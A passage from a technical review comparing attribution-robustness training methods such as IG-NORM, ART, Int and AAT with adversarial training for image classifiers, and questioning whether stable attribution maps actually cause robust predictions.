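Adversarial training had higher adversarial accuracy than IG-NORM on all four datasets, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and higher than IG-SUM-NORM on three, by 3 to 6 points. IG-SUM-NORM led on the fourth, Flower, with 47.06% against 41.91%, a difference of seven images in a test set of 136. On MNIST, adversarial training scored 92.47%, IG-SUM-NORM 88.17%, IG-NORM 81.43%, and an ordinary network 0%.

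IG-NORM's 81.43% is the more surprising result, because the classifier was never trained to label perturbed digits. But the figure depends on the number of segments used in the gradient step. Chen and colleagues retrained IG-NORM on MNIST with 10 to 100 segments, in steps of 10, and adversarial accuracy ranged from 73.41% at 40 segments to 89.36% at 100, with no steady trend. They reported the network with 50 segments because its attribution maps were the most stable. Even the best of the ten runs was three points below adversarial training.

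Boopathy and colleagues later used both methods to train a different small network on MNIST and scored the results on 200 test images at the same budget of 0.3. IG-SUM-NORM reached 88.0%, almost exactly the original figure, but IG-NORM reached 0.5%. IG-NORM still labeled 89.5% of the digits correctly at a budget of 0.1 and 41.0% at 0.2, so it had gained some robustness, but not at the budget used in training. On a second MNIST network it scored 0%. Boopathy and colleagues had cut the number of segments to 5 to save time, which may have weakened the training.

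### ART

Attributional robustness training (ART), from Singh and colleagues, never compares the map before an attack with the map after it. It trains the gradient of the true class's score to point in the same direction as the image, which by their bound also limits how far the gradient map can move. The distance between a gradient map $g$ and the image is

$$d(g, x) = 1 - \cos(g, x),$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

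ART puts this distance into a triplet loss, a type of loss that pulls one item toward a reference and pushes another away from it. Here the reference is the image. Training pulls the gradient $g^y$ of the true class's score toward it and pushes away the gradient $g^{j}$ of the highest-scoring wrong class:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^y, x) - d(g^{j}, x)\big)\Big).$$

If the two gradients are equally far from the image, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the true class's gradient is at distance 0.6 and the rival class's is at 0.9, the loss falls to 0.55. It cannot fall below about 0.13, because the two distances can differ by at most 2.

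For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel, within a budget of 8/255.
2. Three times, move every pixel by 1.5/255 in the direction that raises $L_{\text{attr}}$, and bring any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.
3. Compute the gradients for the true class and the strongest wrong class at the perturbed image.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$.

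Three attack steps can move a pixel by at most 4.5/255 from its random starting point, only a little over half the budget. Singh and colleagues tried more steps and found that neither accuracy nor map stability improved much after three.

The triplet loss also contains gradients, so Singh and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, when they compute $L_{\text{attr}}$. They set $\beta = 50$, which keeps softplus close to ReLU, with a largest difference of 0.014 at $z = 0$. They compute the cross-entropy part of the loss with the ordinary ReLU network.

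An ART classifier thus learns to label perturbed images. These perturbations train its labeling less effectively than those of adversarial training, because the attack is designed to disrupt the alignment between gradient and image, not to change the label.

On CIFAR-10, ART classified 37.58% of test images correctly under an attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 44.07% for adversarial training. ART was more accurate on clean images, at 89.84% compared with 87.32%.

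ART also scored below the baseline on the other datasets, but the gaps varied widely. It scored 43.56% against 50.12% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 84.66% against 87.49% on GTSRB, and 33.08% against 69.85% on Flower. ART had higher clean accuracy on all four datasets, though by less than a point on GTSRB and Flower.

ART's results look better with smaller budgets and other kinds of perturbation. Singh and colleagues found its adversarial accuracy similar to that of adversarial training for CIFAR-10 budgets below 4/255. ART had 39.65% accuracy, against 29.68% for adversarial training, under an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 1.0. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, so the Euclidean attack makes a smaller total change but can concentrate it on a few pixels. Neither network's training included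 such perturbations. ART also led under an attack that rotates and shifts the image, though both accuracies were much lower, at 11.13% and 6.76%.

Singh and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of everyday image damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. ART was more accurate than adversarial training on 14 of them, and its average lead over all 15 was 2.3 points. Its lead on undamaged images was 2.5 points, so most of this advantage may come from its higher clean accuracy.

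On CIFAR-10, ART scored 37.73% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget of 8/255. Two other methods also avoid adversarial training. CURE, which penalizes the curvature of the loss, scored 41.4% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was almost seven points lower. JARN scored only 15.5%, although, like ART, it trains the network's gradients to look like images.

Singh and colleagues combined ART with adversarial training by having the attack raise the cross-entropy together with the alignment loss. The hybrid reached 52.31% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than ART alone and eight points above adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell to 85.33%, and the attribution maps were less stable than ART's but more stable than those from adversarial training.

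### Int and Int2

Boopathy and colleagues penalize changes in class activation maps. For class $c$, region $i$ of the image receives

$$I(x, c)_i = \frac{1}{u} \sum_k w_k^c \, A_{k,i},$$

where $A_{k,i}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in region $i$, $w_k^c$ is the weight that links the pattern to the class, and $u$ is the number of regions. Suppose there are two regions and two patterns. The first pattern has strengths 4 and 0 in the two regions and a weight of 2. The second has strengths 1 and 3 and a weight of −1. The regions then score $(8 - 1)/2 = 3.5$ and $(0 - 3)/2 = -1.5$, and their sum, 2, is the class score.

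The network computes these maps when it computes the class scores, so a penalty on them needs only first derivatives, whereas IG-NORM and ART need second derivatives. This made it practical to train larger networks, for which Boopathy and colleagues found that IG-based training took too much computation.

With $p_i(x')$ for the probability that the network gives class $i$ on the perturbed image, the penalty is

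$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(x, x') = \tfrac12 \big\|I(x,y) - I(x',y)\big\|_1 + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne y} p_i(x') \, \big\|I(x,i) - I(x',i)\big\|_1 .$$

Both versions minimize the cross-entropy on the clean image plus 0.01 times this penalty, and they differ only in how they find $x'$. Int searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, as measured by $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$. Int2 runs the same kind of label attack as adversarial training, then penalizes the change in the maps at the image it finds. To keep training stable, Boopathy and colleagues start with ordinary training and then gradually raise the perturbation budget from zero. They do the same for adversarial training.

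Each network was tested against 200-step PGD attacks at several perturbation budgets. On MNIST, at the training budget of 0.3, a small network's accuracy under attack was 89.0% after adversarial training, 79.0% after Int and 84.5% after Int2. At slightly larger budgets, adversarial training went from best to worst. At 0.35, accuracy was 1.0% after adversarial training, 18.0% after Int and 55.5% after Int2. At 0.4, the corresponding figures were 0%, 14.0% and 38.5%.

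On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, Int and Int2 scored 27.0% and 29.0% at the training budget of 8/255, against 17.0% for adversarial training. At 10/255, Int and Int2 scored 21.0% and 22.0%, against 8.5% for adversarial training. At smaller perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255, the three methods were within about four points of each other.

Int and Int2 also led on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. Int scored 57.0% at 2/255 and 28.0% at 8/255, against 45.5% and 7.0% for adversarial training. However, every network was trained with a budget of 0.003, which is less than 1/255, so all the attacks were at least 2.6 times as large as anything in training. The comparison shows how quickly each method's accuracy falls beyond its training budget, but it includes no test at that budget. Int's lead also came with lower clean accuracy, 66.0% against 79.0% for adversarial training.

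The CIFAR-10 result did not hold on a smaller network, where adversarial training scored 28.5% at 8/255 and Int2 scored 26.0%. Int scored either 21.5% or 23.0%, the lowest of the three in both cases. Its exact score is unclear because the paper's tables for different numbers of attack steps give the same rows of figures different method names. On a second MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, adversarial training scored 53.5%, Int 39.0% and Int2 51.0%.

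The small CIFAR-10 network was also tested on five attacks that resemble snow, stripes or compression damage, none of which was used in training. Adversarial training beat Int on four of them. It beat Int2 on three and tied with it on the snow attack. Int and Int2 beat adversarial training only on a version of the JPEG attack.

Like Singh and colleagues, Boopathy and colleagues tried adding the adversarial loss to their objective. On MNIST at an attack budget of 0.4, Int2 with this loss reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for Int2 alone and 0% for adversarial training alone. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the combination reached 33.5% at the training budget, almost twice the accuracy of adversarial training.

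### Two penalties on top of an adversarial loss

In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) criticized IG-SUM-NORM for treating an equal change on any two pixels as equally bad and for considering only the true class. They kept a similar attack step, which raises the loss plus the 1-norm of its IG scores. They trained the classifier to label the images this attack found, and added two penalties to the gradient step.

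Their contrastive penalty shapes the maps of two classes. A softmax over the pixels turns each IG map into shares that add up to one. The penalty then favors a true-class map that concentrates on a few pixels and a map of the strongest wrong class that spreads evenly over the picture:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{rival}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{true}}).$$

Here $U$ gives every pixel an equal share, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

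Their other penalty applies to changes in the true class's map. If a perturbation pushes a pixel's score toward the opposite sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If it strengthens the score in its existing direction, the penalty is the size of the change times the size of the original score. For a pixel that scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a fall of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel that scores 0.05, the penalty for the same rise is only 0.005.

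Sarkar and colleagues' contrastive penalty is negative when it works as intended, although they argue that it never is. For example, with two pixels, a rival-class map split 50–50 and a true-class map split 90–10, the penalty is $0 - 0.51 = -0.51$. Their objective can therefore be smaller than the adversarial loss, so minimizing it doesn't guarantee protection for labels. Much of that protection may come from the cross-entropy on perturbed images.

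Sarkar and colleagues reported the results closest to adversarial training among the methods of these years. With the same small networks and budgets as Chen and colleagues, they scored 89.53% on MNIST, 71.61% on Fashion-MNIST and 82.33% on GTSRB, in each case 1 to 3 points below adversarial training and above IG-SUM-NORM. On Flower they scored 51.47%, almost ten points above adversarial training.

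They also trained the wide network that Singh and colleagues used. On Flower, it scored 74.26%, compared with 69.85% for adversarial training and 33.08% for ART. On GTSRB, it scored 85.17%, half a percentage point above ART and 2.3 points below adversarial training.

### Scores published since 2022

Later work has mostly combined penalties on attribution maps with adversarial training from the start. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* penalizes the angle between the IG maps of the clean and perturbed images. It also keeps an adversarial loss, because a small angle constrains only the map's direction, so its attribution scores can still shrink, along with the class score.

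The method computes the angle penalty on the images the label attack already found, so it doesn't need a second search. The paper reports that adding the penalty to existing forms of adversarial training improved both map stability and adversarial accuracy. This result is not evidence that stable maps can replace adversarial training.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) directly compares adversarial training with GradNorm, a method that trains without perturbed images. GradNorm penalizes the size of the loss gradient at clean images, so it is closely related to IG-NORM with a single segment. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, GradNorm scored 39.60% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, and adversarial training scored 42%. Under PGD with 50 steps, the scores were 47% and 49%. GradNorm's clean accuracy was 78%, eight points higher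 than adversarial training's. Like ART in 2019, GradNorm was less robust than adversarial training but more accurate on clean images, though the robustness gap was smaller and the attack harder.

Other recent papers on stable maps don't measure prediction robustness. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare training methods on map sensitivity, clean accuracy and training time, and include adversarial training only as a way to get steadier maps. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* reports that work on aligning explanations across transformed images has not tested robustness to attacks on the label, either by experiment or by proof. Most of the direct comparisons therefore still date from 2019 and 2020.

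### What "comparable" meant

Chen and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both describe their methods' adversarial robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training. Boopathy and colleagues claim that their method outperforms adversarial training, especially against large perturbations. The table compares the adversarial accuracies behind these claims, in percent. Each row uses the same network for all methods. An asterisk marks a test that used a larger perturbation budget than training did, or measured the perturbation differently. The attack is PGD except in the last row, which uses AutoAttack.

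| Source of the baseline | Dataset | Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training for stable maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.00 | 92.47 | IG-NORM 81.43; IG-SUM-NORM 88.17; Sarkar and colleagues 89.53 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.01 | 73.01 | IG-NORM 65.95; IG-SUM-NORM 70.26; Sarkar and colleagues 71.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 8/255 | 21.05 | 83.24 | IG-NORM 75.24; IG-SUM-NORM 77.12; Sarkar and colleagues 82.33 |
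| Chen and colleagues | Flower | 8/255 | 0.00 | 41.91 | IG-NORM 24.26; IG-SUM-NORM 47.06; Sarkar and colleagues 51.47 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00 | 44.07 | ART 37.58 |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 8/255 | 0.00 | 50.12 | ART 43.56 |
| Singh and colleagues | GTSRB | 8/255 | 19.9 | 87.49 | ART 84.66; Sarkar and colleagues 85.17 |
| Singh and colleagues | Flower | 8/255 | 0.00 | 69.85 | ART 33.08; Sarkar and colleagues 74.26 |
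| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 1.0* | – | 29.68 | ART 39.65 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | MNIST, small network | 0.3 | 0.0 | 89.0 | Int 79.0; Int2 84.5 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | MNIST, small network | 0.4* | 0.0 | 0.0 | Int 14.0; Int2 38.5 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | MNIST, second network | 0.3 | 0.0 | 53.5 | Int 39.0; Int2 51.0 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | CIFAR-10, larger network | 8/255 | 6.0 | 17.0 | Int 27.0; Int2 29.0 |
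| Boopathy and colleagues | CIFAR-10, larger network | 10/255* | 6.0 | 8.5 | Int 21.0; Int2 22.0 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small network | 8/255 | 0.0 | 28.5 | Int 21.5 or 23.0; Int2 26.0 |
| Boopathy and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 2/255* | 7.0 | 45.5 | Int 57.0; Int2 54.5 |
| *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | – | 42 | GradNorm 39.60 |

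In the rows without an asterisk, adversarial training scored higher in 22 of 27 comparisons, typically by about 5 points, with leads ranging from less than 1 point to 37. "Comparable" therefore meant much better than an ordinary classifier and usually somewhat worse than an adversarially trained one. ART on Flower was not comparable even in this sense, since its 33.08% is closer to the ordinary network's 0% than to adversarial training's 69.85%.

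Three of the five exceptions are on Flower and belong to methods that also train on perturbed images. The other two are Int and Int2 on the larger CIFAR-10 network, where the adversarial training baseline was unusually low. It scored 17.0%, compared with 28.5% on the same group's small network and 44.07% in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ART's 37.58% is higher than Int2's 29.0%, but ART scored below its own baseline and Int2 above its own, so scores from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods.

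## Does attribution stability itself cause the robustness?

Attribution stability alone does not make predictions robust. The classifiers that Ivankay and colleagues trained had attribution maps at least as stable as those of adversarially trained classifiers, but their accuracy under a PGD attack was below 1% on four of five datasets. The methods that did make predictions robust either trained the classifier on perturbed images or limited how much its class scores could change. Either can make predictions robust whether or not the attribution maps are stable.

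### Adversarial training hidden in the objective

Testing whether stable attribution maps make predictions robust requires stabilizing the maps without also training the classifier to resist attacks on its predictions. Most of the methods from 2019 and 2020 do both at once. IG-SUM-NORM, from Chen and colleagues, combines adversarial training with an attribution penalty, which seems to add little protection. Boopathy and colleagues compared it with adversarial training alone on two MNIST networks at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and the robustness scores were within one percentage point of each other on both networks.

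ART also computes its cross-entropy on perturbed images, although its attack ignores the label. Singh and colleagues don't report a run with the cross-entropy on clean images, so it is unknown how much of ART's 37.58% on CIFAR-10 comes from using perturbed ones.

In Int2, the adversarial signal enters through the penalty, which measures how much the maps change at an image found by a label attack. Suppose the true class scores 5 and its only rival 2 on the clean image, and the attack moves these scores to 3 and 4. The network then gives the rival a probability of 0.73. By completeness, each class's map changes by at least 2, so the penalty is at least $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.73 \cdot 2 = 1.73$. Training can lower this bound only by undoing the change in scores that made the attack work, which is also what adversarial training does.

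IG-NORM and Int come closer to testing attribution stability alone, since both learn labels from clean images and search for perturbations that change the maps. But both measure that change with the 1-norm of complete maps, which by completeness also limits how much the model's output can change, so training with either objective stabilizes the output as well as the maps.

### Training on the map alone

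Ivankay and colleagues ran the cleanest test. Their adversarial attributional training (AAT) keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the IG maps of the clean and perturbed images. The penalty is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 0.5 for uncorrelated maps and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated maps. The search for the perturbed image stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so training compares maps almost only at images that keep their predicted label. The objective has no term that trains the classifier to label perturbed images correctly.

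A companion method, AdvAAT, moves the ordinary loss inside the maximum, so the classifier learns to label the image that the attack finds. Both methods use the same map penalty, so comparing them shows what the adversarial loss contributes.

Ivankay and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, for the other three datasets. They attacked the predicted labels with 40 steps of PGD and averaged the results over three training runs. Each table cell lists adversarial accuracy, top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation, in that order.

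| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.1%, 0.43, 0.10 | 92.7%, 0.52, 0.19 | 0.0%, 0.76, 0.72 | 77.1%, 0.77, 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 11.0%, 0.43, 0.20 | 69.9%, 0.71, 0.58 | 0.01%, 0.80, 0.82 | 41.4%, 0.81, 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.0%, 0.17, −0.02 | 43.9%, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.4%, 0.86, 0.70 | 24.9%, 0.90, 0.71 |
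| GTSRB | 0.03 | 14.7%, 0.39, 0.19 | 66.7%, 0.72, 0.64 | 26.9%, 0.75, 0.79 | 65.9%, 0.84, 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.0%, 0.08, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.02%, 0.91, 0.78 | 61.1%, 0.90, 0.79 |

AAT's attribution maps scored higher than those of adversarial training on top-k intersection on every dataset, and on Kendall's correlation on every dataset except Restricted ImageNet, where they tied. Its predictions had almost no resistance to attack except on traffic signs, where AAT scored 12 points above ordinary training but 40 points below adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, AAT's predictions were easier to attack than those of an ordinary classifier.

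AdvAAT's maps were about as stable as AAT's, but its adversarial accuracy was 25 to 77 points higher because of the adversarial loss. The map penalty seems to have reduced this gain, since AdvAAT scored below plain adversarial training on all five datasets, by less than a point on traffic signs and by 28 points on Fashion-MNIST. Ivankay and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. In AdvAAT, a heavier penalty made the maps more stable but lowered adversarial accuracy, which should have risen if stability protected labels.

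They repeated the MNIST experiment with seven ways of initializing the network's weights, this time measuring the stability of plain gradient maps. AAT's adversarial accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 9.1%, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 88.9% to 94.0% for adversarial training. Six of the seven adversarially trained networks had adversarial accuracies between 93.6% and 94.0%, but their Kendall's correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. So networks that are about equally robust can differ widely in how stable their pixel rankings are.

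Ivankay and colleagues concluded from these results that stable maps protect predictions only to a limited extent. This is partly because the Pearson correlation ignores the scale of the scores. The AAT results therefore refute the idea that a stable pattern protects the label, but not the guarantees that rest on 1-norm changes in complete maps, because AAT never limited those changes.

The result also depends on AAT's maps being as stable as they looked. The attribution attack used only seven steps, compared with 300 for Ghorbani and colleagues, and a stronger attack might have changed the maps more. Still, the same attack changed the maps of the adversarially trained networks more than AAT's. The gap on MNIST was large, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.72 for AAT and 0.19 for adversarial training.

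### What ART's ablation separates

Singh and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what ART's alignment loss does. They replaced it with simpler losses and trained each version on CIFAR-10. The table also includes their ordinary, adversarially trained and hybrid classifiers for comparison.

| What training penalizes | Top-k intersection | Kendall's correlation | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
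|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the ordinary loss | 0.40 | 0.49 | 95.26% | 0% |
| Change in the gradient map | 0.75 | 0.71 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Euclidean distance between gradient and image | 0.68 | 0.70 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 0.91 | 0.89 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
| ART (cosine distance, with a wrong class to push away) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 89.84% | 37.50% |
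| ART with an adversarial loss | 0.74 | 0.78 | 85.33% | 52.31% |
| Adversarial training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 87.32% | 44.07% |

Penalizing the change in the gradient map is the most direct way to train for stability. It produced maps about as stable as those from adversarial training, but its adversarial accuracy was only 15.15%, about a third of what adversarial training reached. Even that figure may overstate how much stability contributed, if this version, like ART, also learned to label perturbed images.

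The hybrid of ART and adversarial training had almost the same top-k intersection as the version that penalized gradient change (0.74 against 0.75), but its adversarial accuracy was 37 points higher. Attribution robustness and prediction robustness do not rise and fall together across these classifiers.

The large jump in the table comes from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which more than doubled adversarial accuracy. Singh and colleagues think cosine distance works better because it ignores the difference in scale between a gradient and an image. This suggests that alignment is a cause of robustness, but the change also made the maps more stable, so the ablation doesn't show that alignment alone was responsible.

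A separate experiment supports a role for alignment. When Singh and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the weight on the alignment loss, adversarial accuracy rose until $\lambda$ reached about 0.75 and then leveled off. The cross-entropy loss used perturbed images throughout, so the alignment loss added robustness beyond what training on those images provided. But closer alignment does not always bring more robustness, since ART's gradients align with the image more closely than an adversarially trained network's do, yet its predicted labels are less robust.

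Ivankay and colleagues retrained the alignment method on three datasets and found that its protection depended heavily on the data. On MNIST it scored 2.6%, less than an ordinary classifier, and on Fashion-MNIST it scored 30.5%, against 69.9% for adversarial training. They blame the black pixels that fill most of these pictures. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing to the alignment, whatever its gradient. Training therefore does not control the gradient there, but an attacker can still change the pixel. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 raised the MNIST score to only 12.3%.

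On Restricted ImageNet, the alignment method reached 67.7% adversarial accuracy, half a point below adversarial training, while AAT reached 0.02%. Yet the two methods' attribution maps were almost equally stable, with a top-k intersection of 0.92 for the alignment method and 0.91 for AAT.

Ivankay and colleagues write the objective for their retrained model with the cross-entropy on the clean image, whereas ART computes it on the perturbed image. If they trained the model as written, its Restricted ImageNet score is good evidence that alignment can make predictions robust without training the model to classify perturbed images. If they used ART's own algorithm, the model did have that training, as in the original ART experiments, and it could explain the score.

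### The conflict over IG-NORM

On MNIST at an attack budget of 0.3, IG-NORM's accuracy under attack was 81.43% for Chen and colleagues but only 0.5% for Boopathy and colleagues, who trained a different small network. The low result is unexpected because IG-NORM's penalty is at least as large as the rise in loss that a label attack seeks, which should make it a strong case for stability.

The gap cannot be due to chance, since all ten networks that Chen and colleagues retrained scored above 73%. Boopathy and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size, number of training epochs and 40 attack steps as Chen and colleagues, but a different architecture. They also raised the perturbation budget gradually during training and cut the IG approximation to five segments. Neither group tried the other's network, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

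The IG-NORM network of Boopathy and colleagues labeled 90.5% of digits correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 0.5% after 100. This drop probably depends less on the number of steps than on how far they can move each pixel. Ten steps of 0.01, the step size they used in training on MNIST, can move a pixel by only 0.1, which is less than the full budget. Consistent with this, every method's 10-step accuracy on their second MNIST network is identical at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The IG-NORM network's 90.5% is also close to its 89.5% at a budget of 0.1, and going from 100 to 200 steps changed nothing.

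The failed network's maps were unstable too, so it is not an example of stable attributions with a fragile prediction. When Boopathy and colleagues attacked its class activation maps at a budget of 0.3, Kendall's correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.86 for adversarial training. At a budget of 0.1, the correlation was 0.89 and adversarial accuracy was 89.5%. Both stability and robustness were lost as the budget grew. The simplest explanation is that training did not bring the penalty down at the full budget, which Chen and colleagues had already found difficult. IG-NORM's guarantee may be sound, but developers cannot count on training to achieve it.

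### The evidence from Int

The best evidence for a causal role comes from Int, which, without an adversarial loss, reached 79.0% on MNIST and 27.0% on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that robust interpretation alone helps robust classification, as long as one measures the change in the maps properly.

Adversarial accuracy depended on the weight of the penalty. On the small MNIST network, it rose as the weight increased from zero to 0.01, then fell slightly at higher weights. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 6/255, doubling the weight from 0.005 to 0.01 raised adversarial accuracy by 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

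The choice of classes mattered even more. A version that penalized changes only in the true class's map scored 12.5% on MNIST instead of 79.0%, and 6.5% on the larger CIFAR-10 network, where an ordinary classifier scored 6.0%. Its MNIST maps were still fairly stable, with a Kendall's correlation of 0.69, compared with −0.09 for an ordinary network. The predicted class's map, which a user would normally look at, was therefore reasonably stable even though an attacker could usually fool the classifier.

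Int's penalty discourages both changes in the class score and changes in how that score is distributed across the image. Suppose two regions of an image contribute 4 and 1 to the true class, for a score of 5. If a perturbation changes the contributions to 1 and 4, the score is still 5 and the label is safe, but Int penalizes a change of 6 in the attribution map. If the perturbation changes them to 2 and 0, the score falls to 2, and Int penalizes a change of 3. Only the penalty on redistribution is specific to explanations, since any defense of the label has to discourage changes in class scores.

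A run that penalized score changes alone would show whether the swap part adds protection. Boopathy and colleagues don't report exactly that, but they come closest with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences in output probabilities between the clean and perturbed images. On MNIST, at the perturbation budget used in training, TRADES scored 88.5% and Int 79.0%. At a budget of 0.35, TRADES fell to 0% and Int to 18.0%. On the larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, TRADES scored 17.0%, ten points below Int.

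Stabilizing the maps may therefore add robustness beyond what stabilizing the outputs provides, at least for large perturbations. However, TRADES uses a different attack and a different measure of change, and a ten-point difference on 200 images is 20 images. More stable maps also didn't always come with more robust labels in these experiments. On MNIST at 0.3, Int's maps had a higher Kendall's correlation than those of adversarial training (0.91 against 0.86), but its adversarial accuracy was ten points lower.

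### Gradient size or gradient direction

Two other properties of the gradient could explain why attribution training makes predictions robust. The training may make the gradient small, or make it point toward features that people recognize. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two effects in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*.

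Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the probabilities by about $J\delta$, and they show that

$$\|J\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|s\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \, \cos\!\big(|s|, |V^\top \delta|\big).$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and $s$ lists how strongly $J$ amplifies a change along each of them. Shrinking $\|s\|_2$, the overall size of the derivatives, makes the network harder to attack. But a network must respond to some directions to classify anything, and the attacker, who picks $\delta$ after training, can choose whichever direction the network amplifies most. Noack and colleagues conjecture that a network should use its limited sensitivity for features that people find meaningful, since small perturbations cannot easily fake these.

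Their method, interpretation regularization, trains on clean images only. With $g(x)$ for the gradient of the true class's score and $t(x)$ for a target map, the loss is

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) - \lambda_d \cos\big(g(x), t(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|g(x)\|_2 .$$

The two penalties control direction and size, respectively. The best targets came from applying SmoothGrad to an adversarially trained network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, in this case 50. Noack and colleagues then zeroed every value within one standard deviation of the resulting map's mean, leaving only the strongest features.

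The comparisons were targets from an ordinary network, targets with all pixels randomly scrambled, and Jacobian regularization, which only shrinks the derivatives of all class scores. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent under 40 steps of PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel. Adversarial training here used attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the test used a different kind of attack.

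| Training | MNIST, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.32 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian regularization | 60.58 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Scrambled target | 54.36 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| SmoothGrad target from an ordinary network | 55.98 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| SmoothGrad target from an adversarially trained network | 66.92 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training (source of the target) | 73.01 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

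On MNIST, a scrambled target, which contains no picture of the object, produced nearly four-fifths of the best target's robustness gain over ordinary training. Most of that gain probably comes from the smaller gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the scrambled target produced only about an eighth of the best target's gain, so the gradient's direction mattered much more on harder images and under a stronger attack.

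Noack and colleagues also scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the MNIST targets and trained a network on each version. Adversarial accuracy and gradient size both fell as scrambling increased. Smaller gradients should have raised adversarial accuracy, so the loss must have come from the worse targets. Results from Jacobian regularization support this conclusion, because it produced smaller gradients than interpretation regularization but less robust labels.

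The weakness of this experiment is that the good targets came from an adversarially trained network. Targets from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled ones on CIFAR-10 and barely better on MNIST, so the good targets may have worked by passing on the adversarially trained network's robustness through its gradients. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network, which they take to show that interpretability itself helps. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, the student even beat its teacher, 41.22% to 32.07%. But a smoothed map from a robust network still reflects what that network learned from attacks. Targets drawn by people, or taken from a network not trained on attacks, would make a cleaner test, and the targets from such a network failed here.

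They never attacked the maps either, so the experiment tests whether interpretable gradients protect labels, not whether stable ones do. It is only indirectly relevant to stability. Attribution training often makes the gradient smaller and better aligned, and both effects protected labels here without any penalty on changes in the map.

Penalizing gradient size may also improve robustness more than Noack and colleagues' results suggest. GradNorm, which penalizes only gradient size, came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with 39.60% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The strongest Jacobian regularization in the 2019 experiments reached 11.23% at the same budget, with nearly the same clean accuracy (79% against GradNorm's 78%). The two methods shrink different gradients in different networks, so a weak result for one size penalty is little evidence about the others.

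Together, these experiments suggest that small gradients are the main protection and that good alignment helps further. There is no comparable evidence that a stable ranking of pixels protects predictions, and AAT is strong evidence against it.

### A defense guided by LIME

Recent work still combines several possible causes of robustness. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME, an attribution method that repeatedly blanks out random parts of an image, records the output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

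They treat a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has a high LIME score that a separate, well-trained reference network does not support.
- The output has a steep gradient with respect to it.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

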